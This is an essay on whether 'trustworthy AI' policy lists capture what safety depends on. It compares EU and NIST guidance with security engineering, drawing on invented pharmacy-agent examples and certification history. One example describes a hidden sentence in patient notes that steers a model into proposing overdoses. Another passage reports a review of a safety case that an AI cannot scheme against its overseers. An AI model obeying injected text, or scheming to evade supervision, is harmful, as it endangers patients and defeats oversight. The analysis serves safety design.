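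She found that the guidelines generally present trust as good, as something to build, foster, earn, increase, maintain or restore. Only a few warn against blind or excessive trust, and a few suggest there might be an appropriate level. Most treat trust as a means to something else, usually the benefits of AI. The Australian government's framework, for example, describes how AI could improve well-being and the economy, and adds that citizens will need to trust AI applications for this to happen.

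Most of the guidelines overlook uncertainty and vulnerability. Reinhardt argues that people need to trust only when they are unsure of an outcome that puts them at risk. Many of the guidelines recommend transparency as a way to build trust, but someone who fully understands how a system works has less need to trust it, because she knows what it will do. AlgorithmWatch had made the related argument, in its comment on the EU draft, that trusting somebody characteristically means being willing to rely on them without checking.

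Transparency, though, doesn't make a component any less trusted in the security engineer's sense. An engineer who understands every line of a mail guard's code still depends on the guard. Transparency can make her less uncertain about the guard, but only a design change can reduce the harm it could do.

Reinhardt also objects that many authors confuse trust with trustworthiness. People misplace both trust and distrust. They trust a virtual assistant more readily if it has a human voice, though the voice is no evidence that the assistant is reliable. She adds that a company may make an assistant less trustworthy by making it easier to trust, because people should not be lured into trusting. Developers could also build a sound system and be disappointed when the public still refuses to use it.

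Reinhardt's review mostly reports its findings with words such as "few" and "rarely" rather than with counts. She acknowledges a bias towards documents in English, and her collection ends in 2022. However, her main finding doesn't depend on exact numbers, and it fits the policy texts' stated purposes.

### Accepted vulnerability

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, but Annette Baier's account in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is close to the security engineer's. As a first approximation, she defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A person who trusts someone gives them an opportunity to harm her and is confident that they won't take it.

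Baier also argued that people accept this exposure because nobody can look after everything they value alone. They need help with their health, children and property, and helpers can do this work only from a position in which they could also do damage, as a doctor with access to your medical records could. Baier therefore analysed trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Similarly, engineers can't say whether a component is trusted until somebody specifies a policy.

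Baier's account of trust differs from the engineer's in requiring confidence. She distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. Someone who trusts depends on another's good will, and so can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed.

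An engineer would call both the shopkeeper and the guards trusted, whatever the customers feel, because either could let the poison through. Trust in Baier's sense, like the engineer's, does not have to be a choice, although her word "accepted" might suggest otherwise. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) denied that trust must begin with a voluntary act of acceptance, or that the person who trusts must think about betrayal. A patient who can reach only one doctor can therefore trust that doctor in Baier's sense too, provided the patient feels some confidence in the doctor.

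Software has no good will, at least on the usual view, so on Baier's account people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it. They can still trust the company that built it or the hospital that uses it. The engineer's definition doesn't mention motives, so it applies equally to a doctor, a server and a language model.

Baier also noticed that trust usually leaves the trusted person some discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she means well, because nobody entrusted her with decorating. Baier writes that normal people pick up the cues that mark such limits. Engineers can't assume that a program will, which is one reason they write the policy down.

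In *A Point of View*, a BBC essay from ten years after her 2002 Reith lectures on trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wondered whether the common question "How can we restore trust?" misses the point. She argues there and elsewhere that more trust is a poor aim in itself. In her view, people should trust what is trustworthy and refuse to trust what isn't, so they need evidence that they can judge.

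Opinion polls seldom help people decide what to trust. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, O'Neill (2019) accepts that consumer rankings can help, but only if a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. A chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks would probably not count as standardised. In 2019, AlgorithmWatch similarly asked whether users should reconsider their trust each time a developer retrains a system on new data.

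### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

If trust should follow trustworthiness, somebody has to decide which systems are trustworthy. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act made this a question of acceptable risk. The proposal prohibited uses of AI whose risks it classed as "unacceptable". For high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to public benefits, it required the remaining risks to be "acceptable". Providers also had to put these systems through a conformity assessment before selling them, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". A high-risk system therefore counted as trustworthy once the assessor judged its remaining risks acceptable.

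The authors see several problems with this. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the proposal left it largely to the developers, who want to sell the system. Developers of many high-risk systems could rely on their own internal checks. The citizens affected by a system's decisions had no defined role. An assessment before sale also treats trustworthiness as something a system either has or lacks. The authors think institutions have to establish and maintain it through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

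They also doubted that the Act would produce trust. They searched two databases for research on AI and trust in the public sector, found 541 papers, and kept 71 after screening. Only nine of the empirical studies examined what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and according to the authors, none of the nine had participants from the EU. The results were mixed. In one American study, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from human experts, while in another they trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones.

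The best-supported finding was that people trust an AI system more when a human takes part in the decision. In a Japanese experiment on nursing care plans, a larger share of respondents trusted an AI-assisted plan more than a conventional one when they were told that a human remained involved. Laux and colleagues point out that an organisation could exploit this by appointing a reviewer who has little or no effect on the decisions, which might raise public trust without making the system safer.

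Greater openness can even reduce trust. When the United Kingdom required detailed annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists and drug companies seemingly grew. If the reports were accurate, some of that mistrust may have been justified, so O'Neill might see a success in what would be a failure for a policy that aims at high trust.

The article analyses the 2021 proposal, but the Act that the EU passed in 2024 still requires the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. This requirement is less objectionable than the article suggests, since safety engineers also accept some risk because no aircraft or drug is entirely safe. The problem arises when an assessor reports the verdict "trustworthy" without stating which harm she considered, how likely it remains, and who agreed to bear it. A patient who reads only the verdict can't tell whether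 she would have accepted the same risk.

### Objections to the phrase itself

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the EU expert group, attacked the guidelines' central idea as soon as they appeared. In an April 2019 article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he argued that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He considered it a marketing story to reassure future customers. AlgorithmWatch had counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics and 5 people from civil society among the group's 52 experts.

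Metzinger's complaint about the group's work is more relevant here than his complaint about the word. He helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, other members pressed for softer language, and the final guidelines describe such uses as concerns. Red lines resemble a security policy, and without them the group's seven requirements describe good AI but rule out very little. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had produced.

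In her 2018 essay *No One Should Trust Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that trust is a relationship between peers, and that AI is a product that companies build. Engineers can design AI so that others can check what it does and how likely it is to do its job, and the law can then hold the company responsible for harm. On this view, companies should make it unnecessary for the public to trust their AI.

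Bryson's argument works best for systems that engineers can test thoroughly. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because users give it tasks that nobody has tested it on. But that difficulty doesn't justify more trust, since people have less reason to trust a system when nobody can establish how likely it is to do its job.

Defenders of the policy approach have two good replies. First, the EU group asked for AI that deserves trust, not for people to trust AI. Its glossary covers the people and processes around a system, so the group can accept Metzinger's point that machines have no character and still keep its requirements. Second, people lose something when they refuse to use a sound system. For example, patients are worse off if distrust keeps a hospital from using software that detects tumours radiologists miss. Laux and colleagues themselves call the policymakers' strategy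 "not unfounded", because nobody can order people to trust, and showing them that a system is trustworthy is the most promising way to start.

A simple calculation shows when greater trust does good. Suppose that a share *p* of AI systems is sound, that adopting a sound one brings a benefit *b*, and that adopting an unsound one causes a loss *L*. If people can't tell them apart, the average value of adopting a system is

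V = p × b − (1 − p) × L

Suppose 80 percent of AI systems are sound, and each sound system brings a benefit of 1. If each unsound system causes a loss of 2, the average value of adopting a system is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so a campaign that persuades people to adopt more AI does good even if they don't learn which systems are sound. If the loss is 5, the average is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the same campaign does harm. Making more of the systems sound helps in both cases; with a loss of 5, the average rises to 0.4 if 90 percent are sound. People who could recognise the sound systems and adopt only those would avoid the losses.

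The figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Someone who thinks of AI as office software, where mistakes do little harm, has reason to worry about too little trust, while someone who thinks of AI in power stations or weapons has reason to worry about too much.

### Distrust built into institutions

Reinhardt suggested that societies may need binding standards, compulsory audits and monitoring more than greater trust in AI. She called these institutionalised distrust and compared them with the checks and balances of a democracy, which exist because no branch of government can be relied on to restrain itself.

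Chiara Toscano develops this idea for the workplace in a chapter of *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025). She argues that EU law should assume that companies may abuse AI, and that workers can reasonably accept decisions made with AI only if the law makes this assumption. Audits and certification then make companies open their processes to inspection. She writes that building too little distrust into the law leads to blind reliance on AI, while a loss of public trust can lead people to reject it outright.

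This is the closest that writers on AI policy come to the security engineer's attitude. But legislators who distrust a company usually demand records, tests and supervision, while an engineer who distrusts a component can also redesign the system so that the component can't do the damage, for instance by never giving it the password.

In the same collection, Mehmet Unver criticises the Act for replacing trust with compliance. He warns of a "trust gap" between systems that meet the rules and systems that people trust, and wants citizens' panels and civil society to take part in oversight. His chapter argues that this gap exists but doesn't measure it. Public participation could help decide which risks are acceptable, since that is a value judgement, but a citizens' panel can't find a flaw in a program. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) describes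 similar criticism in healthcare, where a focus on reducing risk may neglect the relationships among patients, providers and regulators that trust involves.

In *Beyond Digital Pessimism*, Richards, Hartzog and colleagues (2026) argue that EU lawmakers focus too heavily on preventing harm and should actively build trust. They propose legal duties for companies, including a duty of loyalty that would require a company to put consumers' interests before its own. This duty would be a legal substitute for the good will in Baier's definition and would give people a better reason to trust the company, though a loyal company can still build a faulty product.

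Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems will carry the CE marking, the sign of conformity with EU rules, and most people will see only that mark. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, describe it as a shortcut for judging whether to rely on a system. The shortcut is useful because few buyers could examine a system themselves. But whoever assesses the system then becomes trusted in the engineer's sense, because a careless assessment can let an unsound system through to everyone who relies on the mark.

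### NIST's two vocabularies

NIST publishes guidance in both traditions. Its AI framework is meant to cultivate public trust, while its guide for security engineers, Special Publication 800-160, advises caution about trust. The revised first volume, *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), describes trust as a belief that something will meet expectations, which people can hold even when the thing doesn't deserve it, whereas trustworthiness has to be demonstrated with evidence.

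One of its design principles, "minimal trusted elements", requires a system to have as few trusted elements as practicable. Another requires elements whose failure would have worse consequences to be more trustworthy, with stronger evidence to show it. The AI framework's seven characteristics include no counterpart to either principle, so a developer can work through all seven without listing the components that could cause harm.

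NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Special Publication 800-207, applies the same caution to networks. Organisations used to put a firewall around their network and let anyone inside move around fairly freely, so an intruder who got past the firewall could reach much of the network. Under zero trust, being inside the building or belonging to the organisation is not enough to give a user or device access.

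Suppose a nurse uses a laptop to request a patient's record. A "policy enforcement point" between the laptop and the record holds the request. A "policy engine" checks who the nurse is, whether the laptop has its security updates, and whether the request fits the hospital's rules. If the engine approves the request, a "policy administrator" signals the enforcement point to open a connection to the system that holds the record, and can signal it to close the connection if something changes. This arrangement resembles the reference monitor of 1972, but its parts are spread across a network.

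The name "zero trust" is misleading, because the hospital still trusts the components that make and enforce these decisions. An attacker who takes over the policy engine can grant himself access to the records, and NIST lists interference with the decision process among the threats to such a network. Zero trust removes the automatic trust in every laptop and account behind the firewall, leaving a smaller set of trusted components that engineers can examine more closely.

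NIST's two kinds of guidance are compatible. The public can have more confidence in a hospital because its engineers have reduced the number of components that could leak a record. The conflict arises when an organisation adopts AI by giving it work that somebody used to check. Suppose an agency uses AI to draft decisions on disability benefits, and a caseworker checks each draft against the claimant's file. If her review reliably catches wrongful refusals, the AI is not trusted for the policy that no eligible person loses benefits. If the drafts prove popular and the agency drops the review to save money, the AI becomes trusted for that policy, even though the software hasn't changed. A policymaker who measures uptake would count this as progress, while an engineer would record a new way for the system to fail and ask what evidence justified the change.

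## Do the listed properties show what safety depends on?

When the benefits agency dropped its caseworkers' review, the AI became trusted although nobody had changed the software. An assessor who examined that software before and after the decision would have found it equally accurate, private, explainable and fair. The same thing can happen with any of the lists in the four policy texts, as a short argument shows:

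1. A safety claim has a set of dependencies.
2. The lists describe properties of a system, or duties of the people who make and use it. They do not describe that set.
3. Two systems can receive the same assessment against a list and have different dependencies.
4. So the assessment does not identify the dependencies.

The dependencies, as before, can be people and assumptions as well as components.

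The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which a single pair of systems is enough to prove. Let *a*(S) be the result of assessing a system S, and *d*(S) its dependencies. If *a*(A) = *a*(B) but *d*(A) ≠ *d*(B), no rule can derive dependencies from results, because it would have to give two different answers for the same result. Similarly, two patients with different illnesses can both have a temperature of 39 degrees, so a doctor can't identify the illness from the temperature alone.

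### Two pharmacy systems

The following example and its figures are fictitious. Two hospital pharmacies use the same AI model in an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent reads a doctor's order and the patient's notes, then proposes a dose. It proposes an overdose for one in 10,000 ordinary orders.

In system A, the proposal goes straight to the machine that dispenses the drug. In system B, it goes first to a small rule checker, which looks up the maximum dose for a patient of that age and weight and blocks anything higher. Proposals can reach the dispensing machine only through the checker. It misses 1 overdose in 1,000 because its table lacks a few rarely used drugs.

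System A therefore dispenses an overdose in 1 order in 10,000. In system B the model and the checker must both fail on the same order. If their failures are independent, the probability is

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

or 1 order in 10 million.

An assessor now puts 1,000 test orders through each system. System A shows no overdose with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and system B almost certainly shows none, so both get a clean result about nine times in ten. The rest of the assessment can also come out the same, because the model gives the same explanations, uses the same records and treats groups of patients alike in both hospitals, and the hospitals may document their systems equally well.

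Then somebody discovers that hiding a certain sentence in a referral letter makes the model propose an overdose in 1 order in 10. System A dispenses all of these overdoses. If the checker's misses stay independent of the attack, System B dispenses an overdose in 1 order in 10,000, which is the same as A's rate on an ordinary day. If each pharmacy handles 500 orders a day and the attacker gets the sentence into the notes for all of them, A dispenses about 50 overdoses a day and B about one every 20 days.

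To list the dependencies, we need a claim. Suppose it is that no more than 1 order in 1,000 will lead to an overdose, whatever anyone writes in the patient's notes. (A real hospital would want a much stricter claim, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI model, and the supplier who updates it** | Dependency | Not a dependency, if the checker's miss rate holds |
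| **People who can add text to a patient's notes** | Dependency | Only if they can steer the model towards drugs that the checker misses |
| **The rule checker and its table of maximum doses** | Absent | Dependency |
| **The staff who keep the table up to date** | Absent | Dependency |
| **The restriction that only the checker can send orders to the dispensing machine** | Absent | Dependency |
| **The computers involved** | Those that run the model and pass on its orders | Those that run the checker and pass on its orders |
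| **The patient's recorded age and weight** | Dependency | Dependency |
| **The dispensing machine** | Dependency | Dependency |

In system B, the claim would hold even if the model proposed an overdose on every order, because the checker would let through only 1 in 1,000. If the limit were 1 order in 5,000, the model would be a dependency in both systems. It would have to keep its overdoses to 1 order in 5,000 in A, but only to 1 in 5 in B.

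B's advantage depends on the checker and the model failing independently, and that independence is easy to lose. An attacker who learns which drugs are missing from the table can steer the model towards those drugs. The checker then misses every overdose, and B is as dangerous as A. The hospital could cause a similar problem by having the same model write the table, since the model might overlook the same drugs both times. In an interview for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a telecoms practitioner wanted AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails to come from separate systems, much as companies keep developers and testers apart. Using separate systems is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because two models can learn the same mistake from the same textbook.

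### Testing against an attacker

Even without an attacker, the assessor's 1,000 clean orders are weaker evidence than they look. A system that dispensed an overdose in 3 of every 1,000 orders would still pass the test about 5 percent of the time. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean result rules out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times A's actual rate. If the assessor tested 30,000 ordinary orders, she would have a 95 percent chance of seeing A fail at least once, which would let her tell it apart from B.

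More testing of this kind would not reveal the attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as people keep using it in the same conditions. (A car that failed once in a million miles on average would still pass the test 37 percent of the time.) Any such estimate assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, and an attacker tries to make that assumption false.

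Suppose the harmful sentence appears by chance in one referral letter in a billion. It barely affects the overdose rate on ordinary orders, and the assessor could test for years without encountering it. But the attacker deliberately puts it in every letter he can reach.

Security engineers knew this problem long before language models. *Security: Where Testing Fails* (Irvine, 2000) describes a computer with a planted secret user name and password, each eight characters long, that together give complete control. There are about 10³⁸ combinations. Irvine estimates that a billion machines, each running 10 million tests a second, would need 10¹⁴ years to try them all, about 10,000 times the age of the universe. There are even more possible referral letters. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different strings of 50 words, although most of them are gibberish.

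Access to the code may help less than one would hope. In Irvine's example, the trap is in the software that drives the sound card, which reads the keyboard as the user types, whereas an inspector would look first in the login program. She also reports that a team of authorised attackers in the 1960s told an operating system's developers that it had planted something in their system, and the developers still couldn't find it. Irvine explains that ordinary developers want to know what a system will do, while security engineers need assurance about what it will not do. No number of good results can provide that assurance, though a single bad result can rule it out.

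An assessor can hire a red team to attack the model. This gives much better evidence than testing a random sample of inputs, because the red team searches for bad inputs as an attacker would. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that a red team can miss a serious failure. The tiger teams that broke into military computers had the same limit.

Testing is more promising for system B. The checker takes only a drug, dose, age and weight, so a pharmacist could compare every entry in its table with a reference book, and an engineer could read all of its code. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends this kind of design. It argues that tests alone are rarely enough for software that must be very dependable, and that engineers will have to infer properties of the whole system by analysing a fairly small part. An assessor can do that for B only if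 she knows that the checker is the part to analyse.

### Whether safety has a set of dependencies

Work in software engineering supports premise 1. The National Research Council committee held that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state what it covers. Kang and Jackson (2010), in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, propose building a system so that each critical requirement depends on a small, reliable subset of its components, which they call a trusted base. The engineer then has to argue that this base is sufficient for the requirement. For systems built this way, people can write down and check the set in premise 1.

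System safety, the engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson, raises a serious objection. *When Openness Fails* (2025) summarises its view that safety is an emergent property of a whole system rather than of individual components. Safety comes from interactions, such as the one between a car's brakes and its self-driving software, and from constraints, such as the required braking distance. Suppose the brakes stop the car in 50 metres, as their maker specified, and the software works as its designers intended but allows only 40 metres. The car crashes although no component has failed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) therefore recommends looking for hazards at the level of the system and criticises AI safety research for concentrating on the technical parts.

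This objection works only against a narrow version of premise 1, in which every dependency is a part. Here a dependency can also be an assumption, and the crash happened because the assumption about braking distance was false. But Dobbe's advice does affect how people should look for dependencies. An engineer who goes through the car part by part may never write down that the stopping distance assumed by the software must match what the brakes can achieve. She is more likely to find this dependency if she works backwards from the crash, though she still can't be certain that she has found them all.

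The word "set" is also slightly crude, because some failures matter only in combination. An overdose from the model is harmful by itself in system A, but in system B it is harmful only if the checker misses it or somebody has created a way around the checker. A good account of B's dependencies would distinguish failures that do harm alone from those that do harm only in combination.

A recent review of a safety argument shows how much safety can depend on things outside the model. Google DeepMind had argued that its AI was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while evading the people who supervise it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers first had to work out which system the claim was about. They identified eleven components in four layers, covering the model and the tools, memory, controls and people around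 it. Several weaknesses became easy to see only after this step, including the argument's reliance on the assumption that human oversight would be effective. A reviewer who tested the model alone would have had no reason to examine that assumption.

### NIST's risk mapping and third-party provisions

Premise 2 is true of NIST's seven characteristics, but the seven characteristics are only part of its framework. The other part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work of managing risk into four functions, which it calls govern, map, measure and manage. Several of its provisions concern components directly:

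- Under "map", organisations should map risks and benefits for all components of the AI system, including third-party software and data, and identify and document their internal controls for the risks of those components.
- Under "govern", they should have policies for supply chain risks, and plans for failures in high-risk data or AI systems that come from third parties.
- Under "measure", they should monitor the components as well as the system while it is in use, and demonstrate that the system can fail safely.
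- Under "manage", they should regularly monitor third-party resources, including any pre-trained model that they build on.

The Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions, is more concrete. NIST suggests listing all the third-party hardware, software, data and foundation models that a system requires. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build.) It also suggests reviewing redundancies in case a supplier stops providing adequate support, and treating a supplier's obstruction of the risk mapping as a sign of higher risk.

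So NIST does address dependencies. A hospital that followed these provisions carefully would list the model's supplier for both systems and document the checker as an internal control in system B. Its assessor would then see at once that A and B differ.

But an inventory can leave out how the parts connect. A hypothetical system C has the same components as B, but to avoid delays, its designers let an order go straight to the dispensing machine when the checker takes too long to respond, which normally happens with 1 order in 100. C dispenses an overdose in about 1 ordinary order in 900,000, so it will almost certainly pass the assessor's test. When the attacker's sentence is in every patient's notes, the rate rises to about 1 in 900, which already makes the hospital's claim false. If the attacker also floods the checker with requests, every order skips the checker, and the rate is 1 in 10,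 as in system A.

B and C have the same inventory and the same documented controls. To tell them apart, an assessor has to ask whether anything can reach the dispensing machine without passing through the checker. James P. Anderson's panel addressed this question for reference monitors in 1972 by requiring that they always be invoked. The Core contains no such requirement. An assessor might still find the shortcut while checking whether C can fail safely, but that would depend on how thorough she is.

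NIST also lets organisations choose which categories to apply and borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as suit them. This flexibility makes sense for voluntary guidance that a small shop and a large bank might both use. But a buyer who hears that a company "uses the NIST framework" doesn't learn whether the company has mapped its components at all.

Mapping can be difficult even for a willing company. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the full document to which the Core belongs, warns that a developer and a deployer may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not reveal its methods. So the hospital may know that it depends on the model's supplier but be unable to find out how the supplier tests an update.

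NIST has since moved further in this direction. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity guidance to AI. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the draft encourages companies to take account of AI supply chains, infrastructure and other dependencies, and recommends making sure the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI. Asking what an outcome relies on is close to asking what a safety claim depends on, though businesses tend to list the outcomes they want and may leave out possible harms.

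### The wider view of the EU group

The European expert group has a different defence, which is that its guidelines cover the people and processes around an AI system. Its requirement for human oversight would lead an assessor to talk to the pharmacists as well as test the model. Dobbe's work gives this approach some support, since he too considers AI systems together with the people and organisations that interact with them. In system B, the clerk can cause an overdose by forgetting to add a new drug to the table, and someone who assessed only the technology might never meet him.

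The broad guidelines help an assessor notice dependencies like the clerk, but they don't help her recognise which of the things she has noticed can make the claim false. The seven requirements rank equally, so the clerk's table gets no priority over the system's energy use or its accessibility to disabled staff, which deserve attention for their own reasons. If she wants to know about overdoses, she has to start with the overdose and trace what could let it happen, a step the requirements don't include.

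### Whether "secure and resilient" already covers the matter

A defender of the lists could reject premise 3 by denying that A and B deserve the same assessment. NIST relates resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model or its data, and counts protection against attacks as part of security. System A gives out 50 overdoses a day when somebody adds a sentence to the notes. On this reading A isn't secure and resilient, and if an assessor said it was, the error would be in her assessment rather than in the list.

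The objection is right that the assessor in the pharmacy example could have refused A the label. But she would first have had to analyse A's dependencies by imagining an attacker, asking what he could reach, and noticing that nothing stood between the model and the dispensing machine. "Secure and resilient" names the conclusion of that analysis, but the label doesn't include a method for reaching it, and another assessor might award it after checking only passwords and encryption.

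The objection also fails for systems that fully deserve the label. Suppose that in a system D, an experienced pharmacist reviews every proposal instead of a rule checker and catches overdoses equally well. An excellent assessor would correctly find both B and D secure and resilient, but their safety depends on different things. B becomes dangerous when the table goes out of date, while D becomes dangerous when the pharmacist is tired or her manager doubles the number of orders she has to review. A hospital that knows only that its system is secure and resilient doesn't know which of these to watch for. So premise 3 doesn't rely on assessors being careless.

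### Weakest characteristic and weakest component

Improving a system's weakest characteristic, as NIST's remark might suggest, may not make the system safer, because that characteristic may have nothing to do with the harm. Suppose an assessor scores A and B on all seven characteristics, and both do worst on "explainable and interpretable" because they use the same opaque model. A team trying to improve the weakest characteristic would work on better explanations. Neither system would dispense fewer overdoses, because nobody reads the explanations before the machine dispenses the drug.

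Even for components, "only as strong as the weakest" is true only where each one can break the claim by itself. In system B, the checker backs up the model. The model proposes an overdose in one of every 10,000 orders, and the checker misses one overdose in 1,000. The checker has the higher error rate, yet adding it makes the system a thousand times safer on ordinary orders. System C has an equally good checker in a worse position, so an engineer needs to know where a component sits as well as how often it fails.

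### The form of the argument that survives

The argument mostly fails as a criticism of the drafters. NIST does ask about components. The texts don't claim to identify what a particular system's safety depends on, and two of them warn against treating a list as a checklist. Nothing in them prevents a good assessor from tracing every dependency in system B while working through the requirements.

If a reader sees only an assessor's statement that a system has the listed properties, or a score for each, he can't work out what the system's safety depends on. Systems B and D show that this is true even when the assessor is honest and competent. If she published a full report in which she stated the safety claim, showed how the components connect and explained which of them could make the claim false, the reader could tell all four pharmacy systems apart. But he would learn this from her account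 of the dependencies, and the verdict "trustworthy" would add little.

Invented examples prove only that systems with equal results can depend on different things for safety. They don't show how often this happens, which depends on what real certifiers and auditors examine and publish. However, the incentives favor System A over System B. B costs more because somebody has to build the checker and maintain its table. The checker will also sometimes block a high dose that a patient needs. If both systems carry the same certificate, a hospital that compares certificates and prices will buy A.

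## What certificates have covered in computer security

The pharmacy systems were invented examples, but computer security has a real record to compare them with. Laboratories have evaluated the security of products for four decades, and governments and banks have bought products because of the resulting certificates. Researchers have since found serious flaws in some of those products.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

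The US Department of Defense began formal evaluation with the Orange Book of 1985, which also defined the trusted computing base. Ross Anderson (2020) recounts in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a later chapter of his textbook, that the National Security Agency evaluated products against the Orange Book until 2000, at taxpayers' expense. The evaluators worked for the government, which was going to use the products and would suffer from any mistake. An evaluation could take two or three years, and Anderson writes that the products were always obsolete by the end.

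European governments wrote their own criteria, under which vendors arranged the evaluations. After the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed to replace their national schemes with a single standard, the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation. Experts wrote most of it in 1994 and 1995 and largely followed the European model. Under the Orange Book, every system was expected to enforce the same military secrecy rules, but under the Common Criteria a vendor can choose a policy that suits its product. Policies exist for smartcards, voting machines, and the transponders that record when a dustbin was last emptied.

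### How an evaluation works

As *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the process, the vendor writes a document of security claims about its product and gives it to a private testing laboratory, along with evidence for the claims. The laboratory checks the claims against the evidence, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national authority, known as a scheme, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

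The process has its own vocabulary. Suppose the maker of the rule checker in pharmacy system B wanted a certificate for it:

| Term | Meaning | For the rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Target of evaluation** | The part of the product that the laboratory examines | The checker's program and its table of maximum doses |
| **Protection profile** | Requirements for a whole class of products | Any dose checker must block doses above a set maximum |
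| **Security target** | The vendor's claims for this one product | Version 2.1 blocks any dose above the maximum in its table |
| **Evaluation assurance level** | How rigorously the laboratory examines the product, from 1 to 7 | Level 4 |
| **Assumptions about the environment** | What has to be true outside the target | Every order passes through the checker, and the recorded weight is right |

Functional testing is enough for level 1, while level 7 also requires a formally verified design. In 2020, according to Anderson, only 85 of 1,472 certified products had reached level 6 or above. The cost helps to explain this. OK Labs, the microkernel company, cited an industry estimate of $10,000 per line of code at level 7 in *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems*, which would come to $200 million for its own 20,000 lines. (The company was promoting mathematical proof as an alternative.)

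The level describes only how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product can earn a high level even if its vendor promised little.

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on his experience as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory to explain that a certificate covers only one version of a product, in one configuration, measured against one security target. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers have to choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and a patched version that the certificate doesn't cover. Schemes can extend a certificate to minor updates, but Patel writes that they work more slowly than attackers do.

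Vendors can also turn a security function into an assumption. If the security target states that the customer's own directory will check passwords, the laboratory doesn't test password checking. Each decision may be reasonable, but Patel warns that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the public documents behind Common Criteria certificates, describes a certified network camera. Its certification report includes the assumption that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, which is where many attackers would start.

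### Windows 2000

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a certificate at level 4, about the highest level that commercial products usually reached. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) noted that the company had "heavily touted" the certificate.

The laboratory had evaluated Windows against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions. The profile is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to get past security. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro focused on these assumptions in a well-known critique, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), which he posted to a mailing list that November. Janovsky and colleagues cite it to show that a level has little practical meaning unless one knows the situation the evaluators had in mind. Shapiro also objected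 to the profile's description of its setting as one with a "moderate" level of risk. He thought the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were because it feared that people would consider assurance impossibly difficult, and he called this "grade inflation".

Roughly speaking, the evaluators had examined whether Windows 2000 could keep well-meaning colleagues out of one another's files. But many customers connected it to the internet, where they needed protection from malicious strangers. The certificate could be entirely correct and still give these customers almost no evidence that Windows would protect them from such attackers.

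A blog post in reply, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), complained that people kept linking to Shapiro's critique as if it had discredited the Common Criteria. It argued that the real problem was people misunderstanding and overstating what a level means. The two views are compatible. The profile publicly stated its assumption about friendly users, but a buyer who heard only "level 4" would not have learned of it.

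### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

In 2017 researchers published ROCA, an attack on chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generate pairs of RSA keys. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other private, and nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one. Infineon's software library generated keys with a recognisable statistical pattern that made this calculation practical, so an attacker didn't need to touch the chip. Laboratories had certified affected chips at high levels, and according to Patel, they had claimed in their analysis that the chips would resist even highly capable attackers.

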